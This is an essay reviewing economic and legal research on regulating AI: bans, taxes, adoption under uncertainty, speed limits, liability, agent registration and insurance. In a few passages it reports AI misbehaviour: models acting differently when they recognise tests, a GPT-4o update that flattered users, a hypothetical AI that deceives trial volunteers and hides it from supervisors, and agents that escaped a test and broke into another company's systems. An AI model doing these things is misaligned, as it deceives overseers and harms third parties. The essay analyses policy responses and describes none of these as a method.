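For this situation they propose a temporary ban. The government sets a level of damage and a date, and sectors where the technology could do more than that level of damage may not use it until that date. They prove that some such ban always beats no regulation if firms ignore part of the damage, and that combining a ban with a uniform tax generally does better than either alone. They call the policy a "regulatory sandbox", though the term usually means a supervised trial with a few customers.

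*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several AI taxes proposed or approved in American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an AI tax, with attention to data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. As Faivre and Cen describe them, these measures deal with energy bills or with sharing the gains from AI, and none taxes more dangerous uses of AI at a higher rate.

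One reason is that utilities already meter electricity, while nobody measures the chance of a disaster. Even an electricity tax requires deciding which computing counts as AI, and companies can move their computing to places with lower taxes. On the other hand, governments already have tax offices and auditors, the money could pay for AI inspectors, and the US Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. So a tax on AI may be a good way to fund safety work even if it is too crude to steer companies away from the riskiest uses.

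Taxes have another problem if companies and regulators disagree about the risk. The developer in the earlier example can spend $10 million on testing to prevent a possible $3 billion accident. Suppose it would have to pay for any damage, and the regulator puts the chance of an accident at 1% while the developer puts it at 0.1%. The developer then expects to pay $3 million instead of $30 million, so it skips the test. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that charging in advance doesn't fully solve this. The correct charge depends on what the developer believes, and a developer that knows this will pretend to be worried to pay less.

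Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore prefer limits on quantity. If the risk is high enough, the regulator lets a limited number of people use the system, observes the results, and then approves a full release or orders a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, but it needs its own sensible view of the risk, and the trial has to reveal the harm.

### When only use reveals the harm

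Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning of this kind "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of the harms people worry about. A laboratory can't show what happens to schools when every student has a chatbot, or what a social media algorithm does to millions of people who also influence each other.

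Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses a level of AI adoption, x, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, so full adoption always reveals whether AI is harmful. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ, unrelated to the damage δ in the other model.

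Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. Without any learning, AI is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below b/d, or 25%.

Now let the planner learn from use, and let adoption be reversible. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps AI only if it proved harmless, which is worth δ(1 − μ)b. The sum is positive as long as

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb),

which is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, the first period loses 0.2 on average and the second gains 0.63. A planner who expects AI to do more harm than good should still try it, because the trial shows whether to continue. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the cut-off to 61%, but the draft's own objective gives d + δb.)

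If adoption is irreversible, the planner can't withdraw AI that proves harmful. More adoption still teaches more, but it also leaves society with more of the harm. The best first-period level when some adoption is worthwhile is

x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)]/[2δμ(d − b)],

capped at full adoption. With a 20% chance of harm, this comes to about 69%. (The draft misprints this formula too, in a way that would give 94%.) Adopting 69% is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for adopting fully at once and 0.18 for waiting a period without learning anything. Caution helps here, but not by much.

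| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption, reversible | Best first-period adoption, irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

The 30% row contradicts the draft, in which Gans argues that a pessimistic planner should sometimes adopt a little AI, even irreversibly, in order to learn. With these numbers, the draft's cut-off for doing so is about 33%. But at 30%, the best partial adoption has an expected value of about −0.07, while not adopting has a value of zero. Adopting in order to learn is worthwhile only up to about 28.6%, so a pessimistic planner should adopt irreversibly only in the narrow range from 25% to 28.6%. The best level of adoption in that range is also fairly large, between 41% and 50%.

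Learning can't justify very large risks in this model, even when adoption is reversible. The chance to learn raises the acceptable probability of harm by a factor of less than 1 + δ, which is 1.9 here, however bad the harm is. If the damage were 100 times the benefit, the cut-off would rise from 1% to about 1.9%. If the damage were human extinction, nobody would be left to use what was learned. Gans has in mind misinformation, lost jobs and cybersecurity, and his argument is strong for harms of that kind.

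In the abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy* (2025), Gans still concludes that learning by doing "generally favours acceleration". The journal's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people learn about the harms during it. Gans also notes that countries can learn from each other's experience. Each country then has a reason to let others adopt AI first, so the world may learn too slowly.

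### Small trials and speed limits

A small trial falls between a pause and full adoption. In his June 2024 commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments that find harms while the damage can still be limited. But his model doesn't support small trials when adoption is reversible, because a trial with 1% of users has a 1% chance of revealing the harm. In that case, the planner should adopt fully or not at all.

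Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users reveal more about a harm than later ones. In their model, the chance that a trial reveals the harm depends on its number of users as a share of the number needed to be certain of revealing it. The chance equals that share raised to a power below one. If the power is one half, a trial with 1% of the needed users has a 10% chance of revealing the harm. Because small trials reveal so much for their size, some testing is always better than none when the risk is too high for full release and the release is reversible. Whether this assumption holds depends on the harm. A few hundred testers may well discover that a model gives dangerous medical advice, but they won't discover how it affects an election.

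Even without regulation, competition doesn't always push firms to adopt AI at full speed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of AI adoption by companies, shows that faster progress can make a firm put off full deployment, because systems installed now may soon be obsolete, while making a pilot project more valuable. But a firm that delays for this reason is waiting for better AI, not for evidence about whether the AI harms other people.

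*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The developer learns both as it scales and as time passes, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It also cares too little about harm or gains too much from success.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it made the decision, given what it knows so far. It sets that level as the maximum and revises it as evidence comes in. The developer faces no penalty for staying below the maximum, however slowly it goes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly what it wants.

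The intuition behind the proof is that the developer is biased towards going too fast, so when it still holds back, it does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Society benefits from that option too, so the regulator can leave the slow developers alone and restrain only the fast ones. Under slightly narrower conditions, the speed limit is also the only such rule that the regulator will never want to replace halfway through. This matters because companies plan around what they expect regulators to do later.

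The speed limit works whether people learn mainly by waiting or mainly by doing, so a regulator can adopt it without settling Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman. To decide how high to set the limit, the regulator still needs to know how much each kind of learning reveals. It also has to choose what to count, such as users or computing power. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly allows time to build safeguards, which is a reason to delay even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

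### What tests catch and what companies can undo

Gans's numbers can be used to calculate how well pre-release tests must work to justify delaying adoption. In the irreversible case with a 20% chance of harm, adopting 69% and learning from use is worth 0.43. Waiting one period for laboratory tests is better if they would catch a harmful system at least 47% of the time. If adoption is reversible, waiting is never better at this level of risk, even with perfect tests, because the first period of use is worth having on average and reveals the harm anyway.

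In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company's evaluations before release and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good, which gives reason to doubt such tests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This is close to Gans's reversible case, because only wide use revealed the harm and the company could undo the release.

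Tests may also get less reliable as models improve. In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reported that models took fewer deceptive actions when they recognised they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, a year of laboratory tests that reveal no harm is weaker evidence of safety than Acemoglu and Lensman's rule for updating beliefs implies.

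Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release, so learning in the lab beforehand is most valuable there. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of o3, a model the company already offered without publishing its weights. However, the test covered only the misuses the researchers thought of and the training methods they had, and later users will have better methods.

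A company that keeps the weights can release a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model, under the name Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as the kind of trial their economic model predicts, and note that people used to find it implausible that a company would hold back a product for such a reason. The example shows that companies will sometimes run trials without being forced to, but not that the trials will be as cautious as a regulator would make them, and in the economic model they are less cautious.

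A developer that keeps a model's weights can switch the model off overnight, but other people can't always undo the effects of its use. A hospital that has laid off its clerks can't quickly rehire them, and a school can't give last year's students back the practice they missed. Acemoglu and Lensman describe this irreversibility, which grows as people come to depend on AI, whoever holds the weights. Gans's advice to release and watch is better for a hosted model with modest harms that show up quickly. The case for waiting is stronger for open weights, or for uses that people can't easily give up, provided someone uses the time to run tests that work. The case for the slowdown that AI companies proposed in 2026 likewise depends on using the time to run such tests or build safeguards.

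## Who should pay when AI causes harm

To set a tax or a speed limit, a regulator has to estimate harm before it happens. Under liability, the duty to pay damages to the people one has harmed, the developer decides how much to test. If someone gets hurt, a court then calculates the loss and makes the developer pay. A developer that expects this will treat the victim's loss as one of its own costs and take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

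That argument assumes that the court can identify who caused the harm and that the developer has enough money to pay. Under some rules, it also assumes that the court knows what a careful developer would have done.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose each month of testing costs a developer $10 million and finds fewer faults than the month before:

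| Months of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $12 million | $22 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $4 million | $24 million |

A social planner would test for one month. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the testing and any harm, so it also tests for one month. Under negligence, if the court regards one month as reasonable, the developer spends $10 million on testing and owes no damages, which is cheaper than skipping the test and expecting to pay $30 million. Both rules lead the developer to test for as long as the planner would when the court knows the testing costs and the expected harm.

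Under negligence, if the court wrongly believes that a reasonable developer tests for two months, the developer tests for two months. If the court believes that nobody tests, the developer doesn't either, and outsiders bear the full $30 million. Courts often look at what other companies in the industry do, and in a young industry they may do very little testing. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide how much testing was enough. (Tort law lets people sue over harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it.) Under either rule, the victim must still prove causation. A hospital would have to show that this developer's model made the attack possible, and not a rival's model or an ordinary hacking tool.

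Negligence also leaves the remaining $12 million of expected harm with outsiders. If the model would earn $15 million before testing costs, a developer under negligence tests for a month, releases the model and makes $5 million, even though the model does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the harm and would expect to lose $7 million, so it would not release the model.

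Whether a developer is liable for the remaining $12 million in harm also affects its incentive to fund research. Suppose $5 million of research would produce a better test that cuts that harm to $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would fund the research because it would save $10 million in damages. Under negligence, it would save nothing because it already meets the standard and owes no damages. Weil emphasizes this point because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and following established practice is not enough.

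The main drawback of strict liability is moral hazard among victims. A hospital that expects compensation, for example, may put off a security update. Courts can deal with this by reducing the damages a careless victim receives. They then have to judge what care was reasonable, which strict liability otherwise avoids, but they understand security updates better than the training of a frontier model.

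### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A $2 billion precaution would halve that chance, cutting the expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. Spending $2 billion would therefore save society $5 billion in expectation.

But a court can take no more than the $50 billion the developer has. The developer's expected payment is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, and the precaution lowers it to $0.25 billion. The shareholders would lose money by spending $2 billion to save $0.25 billion, so the developer skips the precaution. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Damages beyond what the company can pay do not deter it.

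The problem affects the two rules differently. If a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it under negligence owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. It saves its whole expected payment instead of half of it:

| Developer's worth | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
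| $400 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

Under strict liability, the $2 billion precaution is worthwhile only for a developer worth at least $400 billion, compared with $200 billion under negligence. Negligence is therefore the better rule when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause. But it relies on judging whether a company took enough care, so strict liability is better when courts can't do that, and both problems arise with frontier AI.

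Unlike a start-up that adapts an open-weight model, Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth far more than $400 billion. These figures are optimistic even for a large company, because a trillion-dollar catastrophe would probably destroy much of its value before any victim collected damages. A large company can also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

### Damages for near misses

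Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. Courts normally award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would also award them when a smaller accident shows that a system could easily have caused a catastrophe.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that has to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

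The example leaves out how likely the lawsuit was. Suppose a system this dangerous causes a smaller accident only one time in ten. When deciding whether to use it, the developer expects to pay a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a risk that costs other people $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to count the full risk. If the chance of a smaller accident is one in fifty, the award would have to be $100 billion, which the $50 billion developer can't pay.

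Weil accepts that the method fails if developers are confident that no smaller accident will come first. It could also fail if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones. For instance, a developer might train its model never to lie to trial volunteers, but not make it more honest in general.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the victim's loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards with a multiple of ten or more would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and in the clinical trial the multiple is 200. In 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and almost all of the $2 billion represents risk to such people. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures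 could drop the requirement of malice, but they can't remove a constitutional limit.

A real near miss came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so ordinary damages would hardly have deterred anyone. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident looks like the case Weil had in mind. But Amodei feared a later, stronger system, and a jury assessing the agents that actually escaped might still have put the risk quite low.

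### Liability as the centre or as a gap-filler

Weil was replying to a Lawfare article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argue that tort law has an important but subsidiary role, mostly to fill gaps until government regulation of frontier AI is in place. They doubt that damages can address very large harms, and they worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Tort law also changes slowly, they say, and some developers may misjudge the risk and go ahead anyway.

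Weil treats harm from AI as an externality. A tax suits carbon dioxide because each tonne adds about as much to global warming as any other, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expects that the risk a developer's decision adds will be hard to estimate in advance, but that victims will often be able to trace the harm to one system. A jury also knows more than a regulator writing a rule beforehand, because it decides after seeing how the system failed.

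Weil answers the objection that tort law is slow by arguing that developers respond to the damages they expect, so a legislature can set the rules before any case reaches court. Because some developers may misjudge the risk, he would also require insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities.

Weil argues against regulation on the grounds that agencies understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that developers facing liability would adopt any clearly worthwhile safety rule anyway. The second claim is false for judgment-proof developers, such as the $50 billion developer that skips the $2 billion precaution even though it is clearly worthwhile. A regulator could order the developer to take that precaution, whatever the developer is worth. This is the best argument for the position of van der Merwe and his co-authors, but it applies only to precautions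 the regulator already knows about. Liability is better at rewarding developers who look for new ones.

Weil himself lists several harms that lawsuits can't address. Political disinformation often has no victim whose loss a court can measure. If Meta published a model's weights and terrorists used them to build a weapon, a court might hold Meta liable. But if Chinese laboratories learned from the same weights, and OpenAI then rushed out an unsafe model to stay ahead, nobody could sue Meta for any harm that model caused. Damages awarded by American courts also do little to deter a developer in another country, or one that its government has taken over.

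Legislators have been divided too. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which relied more on liability, and a year later signed SB 53, which relies on transparency. A commentary from the legal institute LawAI defends that change and argues that stricter liability probably would not make many types of AI system safer. It notes that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A penalty that small will not deter a large company, so any financial deterrent in California has to come from ordinary lawsuits.

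### The developer or the operator

An operator can also prevent harm, often by checking a model's output. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models how the law should divide responsibility when an AI system hallucinates, meaning it gives a confident and plausible answer that is false.

In the model, an expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one. The risky treatment brings a benefit V, but in bad cases, which occur with probability q, it does a larger harm H to the patient. With probability ρ, the AI is reliable and correctly identifies whether the case is bad. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can check for a hallucination at a cost k. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but nobody outside the company can see how much it spends.

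Some invented numbers make the trade-off visible. Let surgery bring a benefit of $20,000 and do $100,000 of harm in 30% of cases. Without further information, surgery loses $10,000 on average, so the doctor should choose the safe treatment. Now let the AI be reliable 80% of the time. The chance that it is hallucinating when it recommends surgery is

[(1 − ρ)/2] / [ρ(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)/2] = 0.10/0.66,

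or about 15%. A check that always catches hallucinations lets the doctor avoid those operations, which is worth 15% of $10,000, or about $1,500. If the check costs $500, the doctor should make it.

A doctor who must pay for harm caused by an AI will check its output. If the developer pays instead, a doctor who cares only about money has no reason to check, because the doctor keeps the benefit of the surgery and the developer bears the loss. Operator liability therefore gives the doctor the right incentives, but it gives the developer no reason to spend money on accuracy. Because customers can't see that spending and therefore won't pay extra for it, the developer will spend the money only if it might have to pay damages.

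The best liability rule changes as the AI improves. At 98% reliability, a recommendation of surgery has only a 1.4% chance of being a hallucination, so checking it is worth about $144, less than the check costs. With these numbers, checking stops being worthwhile once reliability passes about 93%. Above that level, operator liability loses its advantage, while developer liability still gives the developer a reason to improve the AI. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operators should be liable only when their checking is critical and liability makes them check.

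Doctors also care about their patients and their reputations, so some will check the AI's output even when the developer pays for any harm. A more reliable AI can then lead to more harm, because these doctors may stop checking. Suppose a bad outcome does $80,000 of damage to the doctor's reputation. Under developer liability, the check is worth about $600 to the doctor when the AI is 80% reliable, so the doctor makes it. At 85% it is worth about $450 and the doctor stops, although the check would still save more than twice its cost. About 2% of patients then suffer harm from hallucinations that the doctor used to catch.

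Better human oversight can also backfire: if doctors get better at catching errors, the developer may invest less in avoiding them. Developer liability can even make experts use AI less, because they know they won't bother to check its output and fear that missed errors will damage their reputations.

A compromise is to make the developer pay unless the expert failed to check. In the model, this leaves few situations where operator liability is best, mostly those where reputation hardly matters to the expert. But this rule only works if a court can find out whether the expert checked. A lawyer who looked up every case an AI cited can prove it fairly easily, while a doctor who thought hard about a diagnosis may have no record of it.

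The result also depends on operators being unable to see how much the developer spends on safety. De Chiara and colleagues cite an earlier model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, in which making users alone liable works perfectly if users can pay damages and can see how much the manufacturer invests in safety. Trustworthy published test results would therefore strengthen the case for operator liability, because hospitals could pay more for a model that hallucinates less.

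Companies can also reallocate liability by contract. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sued them over material its AI had generated. In the hallucination model, which also applies to copyright, such a promise encourages customers to use the product and commits the company to preventing infringement, because the company will pay for any failures.

The doctor in the model reviews one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, may take thousands of steps before anyone reviews its work. Checking that work takes much more effort, which is a reason to put more of the liability on the developer.

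### Finding someone to sue

An AI agent that buys goods, sends messages or moves money may leave no trace of who is operating it. If only one victim in five can identify the operator, the operator expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm and so takes less care, however strict the law is.

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that the law require AI agents to be registered. Each agent would carry an identifier, which a register would link to a legally responsible person or company. Similarly, a company that does business in an American state normally registers there and names someone to receive court papers, so the people it harms know whom to sue. Hadfield argues more broadly that transformative AI will disrupt how law and regulation work, so legislators need to build this kind of legal infrastructure as well as choose rules.

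Criminals won't register their agents voluntarily. The proposal is more likely to work if banks, shops and online platforms refuse to deal with agents that lack a valid identifier, as banks already refuse to open accounts for anonymous customers. That would not stop an agent that breaks into a system. Even when registration identifies a defendant, the defendant may be unable to pay, since an operator could register a thousand agents in the name of a company with $500 in the bank.

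### Liability and innovation

Companies often warn that liability will stifle innovation, and there is good evidence that it can. In the 1980s a small American company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon. Many failed, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont defended itself successfully but at great expense, and it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

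The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this episode. They found that implant patenting fell by about 35%.

This doesn't show that society was worse off. Patents measure how much companies invent, not how many patients the inventions help or injure, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been as bad as Vitek's. The defendants also differed from frontier developers. DuPont could leave the market because implants were a tiny part of its business, but OpenAI can't stop selling AI. A closer parallel would be a chipmaker or cloud company sued over a customer's model. The damage to innovation also came partly from Vitek's inability to pay, which led patients to sue DuPont.

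In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo also found an effect in the opposite direction. Patenting of medical devices fell in American states after they limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. A likely reason is that doctors who face fewer lawsuits have less incentive to buy equipment that prevents mistakes. Strict rules for operators might likewise create a market for tools that catch AI errors.

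Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special liability rules for AI would deter people from using it and favour well-resourced companies over start-ups and nonprofits. That is plausible for everyday claims, which cost money to defend against even when the defendant wins. For catastrophic harm, the rules may instead favour start-ups, because a start-up with few assets can ignore most of the damages that a rich company would have to pay.

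Weil argues that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But it could also discourage worthwhile projects if much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer, as when other companies copy a medical discovery. Weil proposes subsidising such benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing developers from paying for harm would be a badly aimed subsidy, because those who do the most damage would gain the most.

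### The dispute of September 2026

In his essay, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination among them are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Reporters picked out his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). The waiver concerned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan.

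David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to but to stop asking for favours. In a post, he rejected both an antitrust waiver and an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The next day, 14 September, he told an interviewer that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not demand an antitrust or liability exemption in exchange (凤凰网, 2026, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*). He was still open to transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent.

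On 15 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give the laboratories "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety is to make the creators liable for what they build. On 21 September he told CNBC that the government would not become a "liability shield" and that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

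Bessent seems to have confused a request for an antitrust waiver with a request for limits on damages. The waiver in Amodei's plan would protect rival developers from an antitrust case when they discuss safety, but a hospital could still sue if an AI agent wrecked its computers. The only example FedScoop gives of a developer seeking limits on damages is OpenAI's earlier support for an Illinois state bill. Senator Josh Hawley described Amodei's request more accurately on 17 September, when he complained that AI executives wanted an antitrust exemption as a reward for their warnings.

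Sacks's worry about an approval process has more basis in law. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device bars many lawsuits under state law, but held in 2009 that approval of a drug's label does not. Whether approval of an AI model would protect its developer from lawsuits thus depends on how Congress writes the statute. The wording also matters in a draft AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws and that the company promised to revise it. American tort law is mostly state law, so such a clause could limit victims' rights even if it never mentions liability.

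The AI researcher Gary Marcus agrees that developers should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) points out that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who notes that cars, planes, drugs and financial services all have government standards, verification and incident reporting as well as liability.

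The judgment-proof problem supports Marcus's view. Bessent was talking about a 10% chance of human extinction, and after an extinction there would be no court, no plaintiff and no company to pay. Liability is much better suited to cases like an AI agent hacking a hospital, though even then it may be slow. When Hawley asked Marcus at a 2023 Senate hearing whether lawsuits alone might be enough, Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

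The European Union already regulates AI directly under its AI Act, and from 9 December 2026 a revised directive will also apply strict product liability to software, including AI. Victims will still have to show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim, so under the directive an injured patient could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of its cancelled operations.

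In the United States, Senator Hawley announced a bill at the end of September that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, and a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing under the bill. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. Hawley is also behind a bill, co-sponsored by Senator Richard Blumenthal, that would go beyond lawsuits by having the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI.

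## Insurance for losses larger than a company can pay

A judgment-proof developer ignores the part of a loss that it could never pay, and insurance could make it take that part into account. A start-up worth $200 million whose model has a 1% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage can lose only its $200 million, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. A precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save it only $1 million a year.

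Now suppose the law requires the start-up to carry $2 billion of insurance. An insurer that just breaks even would charge 1% of that, or $20 million a year, but only $10 million if the start-up takes the precaution. The start-up would then spend $5 million on the precaution to save $10 million in premiums. The insurance replaces an uncertain future judgment with a premium due this year. The law has to require the insurance because no start-up would voluntarily pay $20 million to avoid an expected cost of $2 million.

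This works only if the insurer can see whether the start-up takes the precaution. If it can't, moral hazard returns, because the precaution saves the start-up nothing, whereas it saved $1 million when the start-up had no insurance. Insurance then makes victims more likely to be compensated, but it may also increase the number of victims.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer can limit its losses by doing several things a regulator does. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurers charge more for riskier conduct, inspect their customers, refuse to cover anyone who ignores a safety standard and reject claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

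Insurers also have a reason to pay for safety research. A homeowner who fireproofs a house makes the neighbours safer, but they don't pay for that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from the lower risk to every house it insures. Similarly, when an AI developer funds safety research, its rivals share the benefit. An insurer that covered most frontier developers could recover more of the cost than a single developer could.

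*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives historical precedents for insurers reducing risk. In eighteenth-century Philadelphia, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. When electricity created new hazards, property insurers funded standards and certification for electrical equipment. After the Second World War, car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, which contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the century.

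It's hard to tell how much of this the insurers caused. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, so most of the improvement came before crash ratings and airbags. Roads, brakes and medical care were also getting better. Even without insurance, Philadelphians who had watched their neighbours' houses burn had reason to prefer brick, and people had reason to want safer wiring.

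Studies that compare similar people or companies under different rules are better evidence. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after one American state replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance, with premiums based on risk. Costly leaks fell by more than 20%. In another study that Trout cites, drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that an increase in the share of drivers with car insurance led to more traffic deaths, as expected from moral hazard.

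Trout concludes that insurers are most useful against large, rare accidents that hurt people other than the insured company's customers. Markets already punish a company whose product hurts its own customers, and inspecting thousands of small policyholders costs too much. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones.

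Even an attentive insurer may reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report could be used as evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Strict liability would remove much of the benefit of hiding such evidence.

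Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would gain from a market for AI insurance, but completed the research before joining.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and they have no such records for catastrophic AI accidents. Trout replies that every new risk has this problem, and that people can test a live AI system for weaknesses much more cheaply than they can test a nuclear plant. In the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure roughly right, but that depends on what counts as serious. American commercial plants have had one partial meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1975, a rate between the two estimates.

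A bigger difficulty is that AI losses may all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and $200 million would cover all claims in more than 99.8% of years. But if all the operators use the same model and a single fault would cause all of them to have losses, the insurer faces a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs 50 times as much in reserve.

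AI losses also have no obvious upper limit. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of property and liability insurance in total, and that all American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses. A $1 trillion catastrophe would use up nearly all of that, and insurers would still have to pay that year's other claims, such as those from hurricanes and car crashes.

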